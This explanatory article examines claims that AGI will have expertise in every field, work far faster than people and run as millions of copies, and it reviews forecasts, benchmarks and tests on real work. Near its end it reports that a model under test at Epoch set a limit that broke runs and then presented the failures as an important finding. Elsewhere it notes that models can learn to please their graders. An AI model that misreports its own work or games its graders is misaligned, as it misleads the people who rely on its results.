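# Claimed capabilities of artificial general intelligence: expertise in every field, very fast work, and large populations of copies

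## What exactly do proponents say AGI will be able to do?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do almost all the cognitive work people can do. Older AI programs each did one thing, such as play chess. An AGI would write software, check a contract, plan an experiment and take on new kinds of work much as a capable person does. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, says its mission is to build such a system, and several rivals are pursuing something similar under other names.

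No definition of AGI has won general agreement. OpenAI's charter, as reported in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems must handle many kinds of work without a person directing every action. CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* instead describes AGI as a system at the human level in learning, reasoning and cognitive performance. A system could meet OpenAI's definition but not this one if, for instance, it did most paid desk work well but learned new things far more slowly than a person.

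In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser also distinguishes generality from level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman in a narrow area, whereas the first large language models could attempt nearly anything despite being barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that, judged on generality alone, AGI arrived when machines began to have language. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, does not consider machines general if they need the whole internet to learn what they know.

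People who expect AGI soon usually claim more than any of these definitions requires. They say it will have an expert's knowledge of every field, finish in minutes work that takes people weeks, and run as thousands or millions of copies at once. The term doesn't imply any of these abilities, since many people would apply it to a system that matched a good all-round professional, worked at a person's pace, and ran on hardware with room for only a few dozen copies. The three claims need their own arguments, which start from how developers build and run AI systems.

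### Why software differs from a person

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what it writes in response to what it reads. Training sets these weights. The program predicts the next token (a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word) throughout an enormous amount of text, and training adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Later rounds of training reward good answers and completed tasks. The developer then stops changing the weights and saves them as a file.

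Running that file takes additional computing power, which engineers call inference compute. Each running process is an instance, or copy, with its own task and input text. An agent is an instance that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and takes many steps towards a goal.

Each new surgeon needs some twenty-five years of schooling and practice, but once a developer has paid to train a model, it can copy the weights exactly in the time it takes to copy a file. If one instance has expertise in tax law and virology, so does every other instance. One system might combine expertise in many fields because its training text can cover all of them, including more than a person could read in a lifetime.

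Once a model has been trained, new copies need no schooling, and their number depends on the supply of chips, memory and electricity. The chips that trained the model can also run it, so a company that finishes a large training run already has the hardware to run many copies.

Biology limits how quickly a neuron can fire, whereas the same software runs faster on a faster chip. Adding chips does not automatically speed up a single instance, though, because each token depends on the ones before it. A second data centre may double the number of instances without making any of them faster, so the claim that AGI will work very fast needs different evidence from the claim that it will run as many copies.

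All this makes the three abilities possible in principle, but it doesn't make a model skilled, and exact copies of a mediocre model would be just as mediocre.

### The main statements since 1965

The oldest well-known version of the claim comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* dates the paper to 1965, the year people usually cite. Good's definition describes a single machine rather than a population, and gives no figure for its speed. Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay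 *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes Good's forecast that the machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, took the idea apart in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He described three forms:

- Speed superintelligence is a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. His example is a simulated human brain on fast hardware. At ten thousand times the speed of a biological brain, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
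- Collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, vastly outstrips that of any existing cognitive system.
- Quality superintelligence is a system at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, somewhat as people are smarter than other animals.

The claims about very fast work and large populations of copies come fairly directly from Bostrom's speed and collective forms of superintelligence. But Bostrom defined the collective form by what the group achieves, not by its size, so a million copies would not necessarily qualify. The claim about expertise fits his quality form badly. A system that knew every field as well as that field's ordinary experts would have broader knowledge than any person who ever lived, but it might still not think better than the best person in any one field.

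Estimates of the number of copies became prominent in the 2020s. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. His argument about catastrophe required only human-level ability. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast automated AI researchers by about 2027. He estimated that they would be equivalent to perhaps 100 million human researchers and expected them to reach a hundred times human speed soon afterwards, completing a year of work in a few days.

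*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, with Scott Alexander and colleagues, is a month-by-month story about a fictional company. In March 2027 the company runs 200,000 copies of a model that programs better than any person. Together they equal 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. The company's progress on algorithms speeds up only about fourfold, because steps other than coding limit it.

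The best-known phrase is Dario Amodei's "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses it in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

| Statement | Ability | Speed | Copies | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Far beyond any person in every intellectual activity | No figure | One machine | Definition and conditional argument, plus a forecast |
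| Bostrom, 2014 | Vastly smarter than people (quality form) | Much faster than people (speed form) | Many intellects acting as one system (collective form) | Definitions of possible systems |
| Karnofsky, 2022 | About human level | No speed-up needed | Several hundred million for about a year | Conditional: if someone builds it |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AI researcher, later far beyond | About human at first, then 10 to 100 times | About 100 million human equivalents | Forecast for about 2027 |
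| Amodei, 2024 and January 2026 | Above a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | 10 to 100 times | Millions | Definition, with a hedged forecast |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Best human coder, later all AI research | 30 times | 200,000 | Scenario |

The rows describe different systems. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* start with AI that can do AI research and programming, and reach other fields only because these automated researchers then build something better. Karnofsky gives the largest number of actual copies but makes the most modest claims about what each can do. The idea of hundreds of millions of copies, each a genius in every field, combines the boldest entry from each column, and hardly anyone in the table defends that combination as a near-term forecast.

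### Amodei's list, item by item

Amodei gives the fullest specification, a six-part definition of what he calls "powerful AI". He first gave it in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (EDRM, *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*, 2024). He repeated it unchanged in the new essay, which came out in the last week of January 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

1. The model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and he names biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. "Most relevant fields" is weaker than "every field", and his examples are all things a person can do at a desk.
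2. It has every interface open to a person who works remotely: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. Through them it can order materials, direct experiments and give instructions to people, with more skill than the most capable humans in the world.
3. It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to, like a smart employee.
4. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could in theory design its own.
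5. The resources that trained it can run millions of instances, which he says matches the size of computing clusters that people project for about 2027. Each takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups tuned for particular jobs.

He cautions that the response time of the physical world, or of the software the system uses, may limit its speed. This is a large exception, because somebody who grows cells, waits for a supplier or runs a slow simulation spends most of the time on work that faster thinking would not shorten. The figure of 10 to 100 times is therefore a claim about how fast the model reads and acts, not about how much sooner projects will finish.

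Amodei's numbers also vary. Later in the same essay he asks the reader to imagine 50 million geniuses, says that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", and then gives his imaginary country ten cognitive actions for each of ours. If one could simply multiply copies by speed, one million copies at ten times human speed would do the thinking of ten million people, and 50 million at a hundred times would do that of five billion. The phrase "country of geniuses" covers both, but the difference would matter to a security planner.

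The unsigned note *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology* condenses the list to five properties and assesses each. The writer accepts the speed advantage in some domains, though not in real-time learning, and considers the use of digital tools well under way. They see significant obstacles to above-expert ability, long autonomous work and the coordination of many copies. They also object that the list omits robust generalization, abstraction and world models (internal pictures of how things behave). These are one reader's judgements, unsupported by measurements, but they show that a person can accept some parts of the list and not others.

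### The claims in a form that one can test

Each claim needs a wording that could turn out false.

- Expertise: a single model, without separate training for each field, produces work that experts in nearly every field judge at least as good as their own. To test it, choose the fields before looking at the results, let practitioners set the tasks, and hide from the graders who did the work.
- Speed: on a task that takes a skilled person several weeks, the system delivers an acceptable result within minutes of wall-clock time, the time that passes between start and finish. The clock has to run through failed attempts, waiting for tools and any repairs by people.
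- Copies: a million or more instances of one model run at the same moment on hardware that exists, each at the claimed level of skill and speed. Whether their joint output grows in step with their number is a further question, and it needs its own measurement.

The claim of "weeks in minutes" implies a speed at or beyond the top of Amodei's range of ten to a hundred times human speed, even before his exception for the physical world. A forty-hour working week would take four hours at ten times human speed and 24 minutes at a hundred times. Three weeks of work would take 72 minutes even at the higher speed.

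To match the full description, a single system must also pass all three tests at once. A slow model that has produced a brilliant proof and a fast model that answers routine questions are not evidence that one model can be both fast and brilliant.

People also assert these abilities in three different ways, and arguments about AGI often shift from one to another. The first is a report that a system has the ability, which a measurement can settle. The second is an engineering argument that a system could have it if someone built one, based on facts such as the exact copying of software. The third is a forecast that someone will build it soon, which depends on trends in chips, money and research. Good's paper contains a forecast that failed, since the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, but that failure didn't refute his conditional argument about what such a machine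 could do, which people still debate.

Amodei's list defines powerful AI, so it can be wrong only about whether such a system is possible. His forecast is separate and more hedged than its reputation suggests. He writes that powerful AI could be one to two years away or considerably further out, gives "a decent chance" to the shorter timeline and "a very strong chance" to the next few years, and says that nothing in the essay is meant to convey certainty. He bases the forecast mainly on the record of scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and training tasks. He adds that AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and so speeds up work on its successors. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented this as a "strong belief" that the country of geniuses will be here within a year or two, and left out most of his conditions.

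### "AGI has arrived": the statements of September 2026

In September 2026 two prominent executives went from predicting AGI to saying it had arrived. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed it had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Business Standard noted that OpenAI's launch materials did not claim the company had reached AGI.

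Brockman was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said the threshold might lie at the previous model, at Astra or at the next one, and that there had been no single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI. Days before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

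Caporal reports in *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived". Huang had already made a similar announcement in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him when an AI could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, and he answered that it could do so now. Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, reports two qualifications from the same period. Huang pointed out that Fridman had not asked for the company to last, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero percent.

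AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a test in September and that no empirical test is generally accepted, although researchers have proposed many, from Turing's imitation game onwards. It also warns against pooling results from different models. At about the same time, OpenAI announced a proposed proof of a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model produced it, so it cannot be credited to Astra.

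Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, objected that Huang "gave no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed a test of ten very different tasks and agreed to treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. By Marcus's count, Astra manages one or two. Other people would choose different tasks, but anybody can check the score. Ben Goertzel, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that Astra did nothing he could not do himself, but did it faster. One user's impression is weak evidence, but it supports the claim about speed more than the claim about expertise, and the announcement that "AGI has arrived" does not distinguish between the two.

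The announcements also have commercial value to the people who make them. OpenAI sells access to Astra. Nvidia sells the chips, and Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of them, with 400,000 more to come. The commercial value of Amodei's essay is less obvious because it is a warning, but warning that a company's next products may outthink Nobel laureates also signals to investors that the products are strong. The reviewer at EDRM rejects the view that Amodei's earlier essay is merely a sales pitch. Caporal counts 14 companies that present AGI as an opportunity in their filings to the US securities regulator and six that present it as a risk.

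Such an interest is a reason to ask for the measurement, but it does not make the claim false. Good and Bostrom had no AI company to promote when they set out the underlying ideas, and Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI when he wrote *AI 2027*.

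## Can one system know what experts in every field know?

More test scores support the claim about expertise than either of the other two claims. The best models of 2026 do well on written questions with definite answers in more subjects than any person could. It is harder to establish whether they know the rest of what experts know, partly because the tests contain many mistakes.

### Why breadth costs a model so little

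Every copy of a system has what the system learned in training, so a developer can spread the cost of teaching it another specialty over all the copies. If teaching it chemistry costs $10 million and there are 100,000 copies, that is $100 per copy.

In the essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel concludes that a company could sensibly give its AI workers "PhDs in every relevant field". He writes that Llama-7B, a small model with seven billion weights, already contains more knowledge of both particle physics and leaky drains than any non-expert has. If a human-level model needs more than a trillion weights, storing facts in seven billion of them would use less than 1%. Patel is only 25% sure of his general picture of automated firms, but this point about storage does not depend on it.

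Patel expects complex skills and tacit knowledge (what people can do but can't easily put into words) to need many more weights than facts do, so he thinks future models may share most of their facts and still specialize in what they can do. Training text also tends to cover facts better than tacit knowledge. A textbook explains how to run a laboratory test, but often only the technician knows why the test keeps failing in a particular laboratory.

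### What training on checkable problems adds

Predicting text teaches a model what people have written about a field, including their mistakes. Later training can teach it more than this when a problem has an answer that a program can check. The model writes, say, 64 solutions to one problem. A program marks each final answer, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

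Even a weak model can improve this way. A model that solves a problem once in twenty tries has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.95^64) of solving it at least once in 64 independent attempts. A problem it never solves gives it no correct solution to learn from.

The method needs a cheap and reliable way to check answers. In mathematics a program can compare a number with the known answer, and in programming it can run the code against a set of tests. Nothing similar exists for a closing speech to a jury. The developer must pay lawyers to grade the speeches or have another model do it, and the model in training may learn to score well with the grader without becoming more persuasive. Developers could check outcomes in medicine and business, but these may take years to appear. They can therefore give a model far more practice in mathematics and code than in most other professions. Some of the habits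 the model acquires there, such as checking its own steps, probably help in other fields, though they may not help equally in all of them.

### Three tests of expert knowledge

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, has 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting errors that the experts identified in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, although they could use the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

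Most developers report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out. In November 2025 Google claimed 91.9% for its Gemini 3 Pro, which left newer models little room to improve. The experts' 65%, which people often compare with these scores, is for the full set. The two checkers' score on Diamond is perfect because of how the questions were chosen, so it isn't a fair human baseline. The full set does show that clever people from outside a field gain little from a search engine, so a model that does well in all three sciences has knowledge that they can't easily look up.

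Humanity's Last Exam covers a much wider range, with 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects. Specialists around the world wrote the questions, and the organizers tried each one on the leading models and rejected any the models could answer (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Graduate-level reviewers examined the rest, followed by the organizers and other experts. AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra at 57.2% with tools. The exam has no commonly used human baseline, and it is hard to see who could supply one, since hardly anyone specializes in more than one or two of the subjects.

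FrontierMath Tier 4, run by the research group Epoch AI, consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). AGI Society reports that OpenAI gave Astra's score as 97.6%. The benchmark has no general human baseline because each problem requires deep knowledge of one narrow area of mathematics.

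Training on checkable problems could explain the gap between 97.6% and 57.2%, but the gap doesn't prove that explanation. The two tests also differ in difficulty, and the broader one has a lower ceiling than its name suggests.

### Faulty questions and leaked answers

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of all 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba. They accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not decide about 689. Some repairs changed only the worked explanation, which doesn't affect scores. But on the questions whose wording or official answer the researchers corrected, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. On the whole text-only exam, the models' scores rose by roughly 8 to 11 percentage points.

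One faulty question was about a method for speeding up a language model, where one model drafts the text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to say what fraction of the pieces the second model accepts if both are the same model. The official answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that chips make tiny numerical errors. In theory the answer is exactly 1, so a system that understood the method lost the point.

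*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a similar problem from a separate check of physics questions, in which 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions had official answers that were wrong or physically impossible. A physicist who made no mistakes would have scored about 84% on those 99.

The way the organizers chose questions probably made this worse. For illustration, suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong official answers, and the models correctly answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes the 760 sound questions that the models got right and keeps the other 190. It also keeps all 50 faulty ones, because the models' correct answers don't match the official ones. The error rate rises from 5% of the submissions to 21% of the exam. Any test that keeps only questions that models are marked wrong on will collect mistakes this way unless reviewers catch them.

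FrontierMath also had errors. Epoch AI's June 2026 page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrected top tier has 43 problems, and Astra's 97.6% is its score on that set.

Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, so it has an interest in how people rank AI systems, but the Qwen model in the comparison gained no more than most of its rivals. A bigger worry is that Zhai and colleagues used AI models to cross-check the answers. Although human experts made the final decisions, the corrections may still favour answers that models tend to give.

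They also attempted repairs only in fields where they could establish what was correct: mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Among the engineering and humanities questions that failed the first check, reviewers could confirm fewer than 30% of the official answers and left most of the others undecided. So even after the clean-up, the exam is least informative about the fields where training on checkable answers helps least.

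Leaks raise scores. Once questions are public, their answers can end up in the next model's training text, and a model with web access may find them online. Phan and colleagues kept a set of questions private for this reason. A model that does much better on the public questions than on comparable private ones has probably memorized some of the public ones, which readers can't detect from a single published percentage.

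### What an average hides

All three tests consist of questions with one definite answer that somebody already knows. Phan and colleagues limit their claim accordingly, writing that a high score would suggest expert-level ability on "closed-ended academic questions". Much of an expert's knowledge is about which question to ask, which published result to distrust and when the evidence is good enough to act on, and it usually takes a whole piece of work to test that knowledge.

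Even for closed questions, a single overall percentage is a poor measure of breadth. For example, two imaginary systems might be tested in five fields, with specialists scoring 75% in each.

| Field | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 80% | 98% |
| Programming | 80% | 96% |
| Physics | 80% | 86% |
| Medicine | 80% | 70% |
| Law | 80% | 50% |
| Plain average | 80% | 80% |
| Average if mathematics counts for 40% | 80% | 84.5% |

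Both systems average 80%, but A scores above the specialists in every field and B does so in only three. If the exam has extra mathematics questions, as Humanity's Last Exam does, B scores higher overall. In a medical negligence case that depends on one medical question and one legal question, A gets both right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and B only 35% (0.7 × 0.5), if their errors are independent.

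The claim covers nearly every field, so a system's worst fields matter more than its average. Researchers call an uneven profile like B's "jagged". A developer who wanted to show expertise in every field would publish a score for each one, based on enough questions to distinguish real differences from chance.

### Does the model know when it is wrong?

A good specialist knows when to admit uncertainty and refer a question to someone else, such as a cardiologist. Language models have a reputation for instead producing fluent, false statements, called hallucinations. Researchers usually measure part of this problem by having a model state its confidence in each answer and comparing that confidence with how often the model is right.

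One sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence. For each group one takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and then combines the gaps:

calibration error = √( Σ (n_g / N) × (confidence_g − accuracy_g)² )

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total number of answers. A model that gives 90% confidence on every question and gets 40% of them right has an error of 50 points. The code for Humanity's Last Exam uses a smoothed version of this measure.

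In early 2025 Phan and colleagues found errors above 70 points for every model they tested. A year later, results on the same exam were better but still poor. Zhai and colleagues measured errors of 40 points for Claude Opus 4.6, 45 for GPT-5.2 and 73 for the fast version of Grok 4.1. Their corrections to the exam lowered each model's error by 7 to 10 points, because some of the confident answers marked wrong were correct. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

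A more accurate model can be worse calibrated. Gemini 3 Pro had the best accuracy in that comparison, 40.4% on the original exam, with a calibration error of 56 points. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly less accurate, at 39.0%, but its calibration error was 40 points. Claude Opus 4.6 may well be more useful to someone who has to decide which answers to check.

Calibration error doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates, though. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model that always states 0% confidence gets a perfect calibration score if it invents every answer and the worst possible score if every answer is right. The error was also measured on questions that the organizers chose because models failed them, so it doesn't carry over to everyday questions, which models get right far more often.

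The way most tests are scored makes this problem worse. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. Training a model to score well on such tests therefore rewards it for guessing when it doesn't know the answer. If a test deducted nine points for each wrong answer, answering would raise a model's expected score only when it was more than 90% likely to be right, but the scores on a leaderboard would look much less impressive.

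Plain factual errors appear to have become rarer. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks from several fields before its public launch and concluded that its weak spots were no longer simple errors or hallucinations. He had it rebuild a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941 and found no major errors, though he relied partly on other AI systems to check. However, the model wrote confident readings of the poems without looking at what Auden had said about them. It fixed this within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out. These are one person's trials, and a multiple-choice test wouldn't detect the mistakes he describes.

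### Does breadth lead to discoveries?

Some people expect a model with expertise in every field to make discoveries as well as give good answers. They reason that discoveries often come from someone who happens to know two fields, so a model that knows all of them should be able to make every such connection. A hundred fields make 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 / 2), and for many of those pairs there may be nobody alive who is an expert in both.

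In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson gave the classic demonstration that published research can contain connections nobody has made. One body of medical research showed that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Another, which hardly ever cited the first, showed that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of circulation in the fingers and toes, tend to have unusually viscous blood. Swanson combined the two and suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a later clinical trial gave the idea some support. But comparing more pairs of findings also produces more coincidences that look like connections, and someone still has to run trials to test the suggested treatments.

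On 23 September 2026, Anthropic published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, the most prominent recent claim of an AI discovery in biology. The company said Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, was also first noticed as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA, so the comparison raised hopes.

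*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how an Anthropic team chose to look at reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and had many instances of Claude search 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. One find was an unfamiliar family of these enzymes in very large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene sits next to a partner gene and a long row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. Session records show that Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA directly. An ordinary search program sorts sequences by features listed in advance, so it would miss an oddity that nobody had thought to list.

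Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described the same thing. He told elDiarioAR (*Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*) that his team had identified these sequences in 2022 and named them "jumbotrons". He had used Claude heavily for his work, and it had access to his thesis manuscript, the laboratory's shared folders and his email with collaborators. He also rejects the comparison with CRISPR.

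Mestre does not claim to have proof. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he offers two explanations. His material may somehow have reached the model through training. He finds it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists brought much more prior knowledge and guidance to the search than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic did not respond to the reporters' request for comment. A third possibility is that two groups looking at similar data found the same thing independently, as happens fairly often in science.

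Who deserves credit for the discovery is a separate question from what Claude can do. If Mestre's team made the discovery first, Claude's find was not new, but independently rediscovering something unpublished would still be impressive evidence of ability. The evidence would be much weaker if the model had learned from Mestre's files. The session records show that Claude noticed the repeats, but they can't by themselves rule out earlier exposure in training. Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty by letting outsiders examine the complete instructions and search the training data for Mestre's drafts.

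Outside scientists disagree about how much Claude contributed. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told the reporters that Claude "had to use its own judgement about what was interesting", which he considers a real change. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He thinks AI is good at searching through a lot of material for something rare, but much worse at imaginative breakthroughs.

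Even if Anthropic's account is accurate, the enzyme is weak evidence that breadth of knowledge leads to discoveries. Claude searched one kind of data for one family of enzymes, a task that a specialist in that field would recognize. It could have found the result by searching more patiently than any specialist could and noticing an odd pattern, without connecting distant fields. The team also hasn't worked out what the sequences do, so it is too early to say whether they will be useful for gene editing.

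## Does expert knowledge mean the system can do an expert's job?

Exams leave out most of an expert's work. An accountant has to find out which of a client's problems matter, notice an invoice that looks wrong, decide when the accounts are good enough to sign, and talk the client out of a bad habit. On tests built from real work, the best systems of late 2026 fail more often than their exam scores would lead you to expect, although they do far better than the systems of a year earlier.

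### What a job needs besides knowledge

At work, unlike in an exam, somebody first has to choose the problem. A manager who asks why sales fell in March may need to know whether to close a shop, in which case even a perfect answer to her question would be of little use.

Much of the skill in expert work is tacit, such as an experienced editor's sense of which paragraph to cut, and training text covers it poorly. Experts also need to judge the quality of their own work, which matters most when nobody is supervising. A worker who can't tell a good chart from a bad one will confidently hand in the first version instead of revising it until it is good.

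People also learn on the job for months. A model's weights normally stay fixed, so an instance that has worked for a firm for a year still has the weights it started with. Developers partly make up for this by having the model keep notes and read them before each task. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's preference for figures in euros, but less well for skills, which are hard to learn from written notes. A developer can also train the next version on records of the work, if the firm agrees to share them.

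People and physical objects also make an expert's job difficult. Customers may ask for something other than what they want, and cell cultures may die for no obvious reason. Most tests of AI on real work leave these difficulties out because researchers can't easily reproduce or score them.

### Office documents and freelance projects

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on the kind of finished product that office workers hand over, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations from nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned pieces of their own work into 1,320 tasks. For 220 of these, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabelled human and model products. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

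The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. A model as good as the professionals would score about 50%, or a little more because ties count as successes. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2.

The graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, and they could sometimes guess which product was the model's, for instance because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. They also cared about appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout, while GPT-5 was strong at following instructions and calculating correctly. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work, partly by turning its files into images and looking at them, graders preferred it five percentage points more often. Some of its losses had therefore come from careless mistakes that checking could fix, rather than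 from a lack of knowledge.

AI agents did much worse that same autumn in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which collected 240 complete projects, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork. The projects include animated videos, architectural plans, product designs, games and data analysis. Each has the original brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. Three evaluators compared the AI's version with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%).

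Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI products and missing parts in 36%. Failures included a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes and a house that looked different from one view to the next.

Scores have since risen quickly. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November, compared with about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra amounts to one project out of 240, which is too small to show which is better. Fable 5.2's lead over both is far too large to be luck, but the figures come from Anthropic, which sells Fable.

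Better models account for only part of the rise. The early agents had a budget of $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July the testers allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave the agents more than 30 professional applications. They also added a second agent that criticized each product until it approved the work or the money ran out. An employer could buy the same help, so the higher scores are real, but they measure a model together with its tools.

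### Why the two tests disagree

In late 2025, AI came close to parity with professionals on GDPval but failed almost all of the freelance projects in the other test. Much of this difference is due to the kind of work tested. Many GDPval tasks involve writing, searching and administration, which models do comparatively well. The freelance projects more often require looking at a drawing, listening to a recording or operating specialist software.

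The freelance projects also took people longer, a median of 11.5 hours, whereas *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median of 2.34 hours for GDPval's public tasks. This difference may matter less than it seems, because when the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken people, the models did no worse on the long ones. The models could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished some coding in a few minutes that would take a person hours.

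The standard for success differs too. A GDPval grader picks the better of two products, so a flawed one can still win. A freelance project fails if the client would reject it, even when most of it is good. If a project has six independent parts and an agent does each one acceptably 80% of the time, it completes the whole project only 26% of the time (0.8^6).

Epoch AI found the same difference between mostly right and acceptable work when it tested models on its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every product if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the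 models under test. The average excludes a simple charting task that Epoch dropped because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time. Epoch now partly automates that step.

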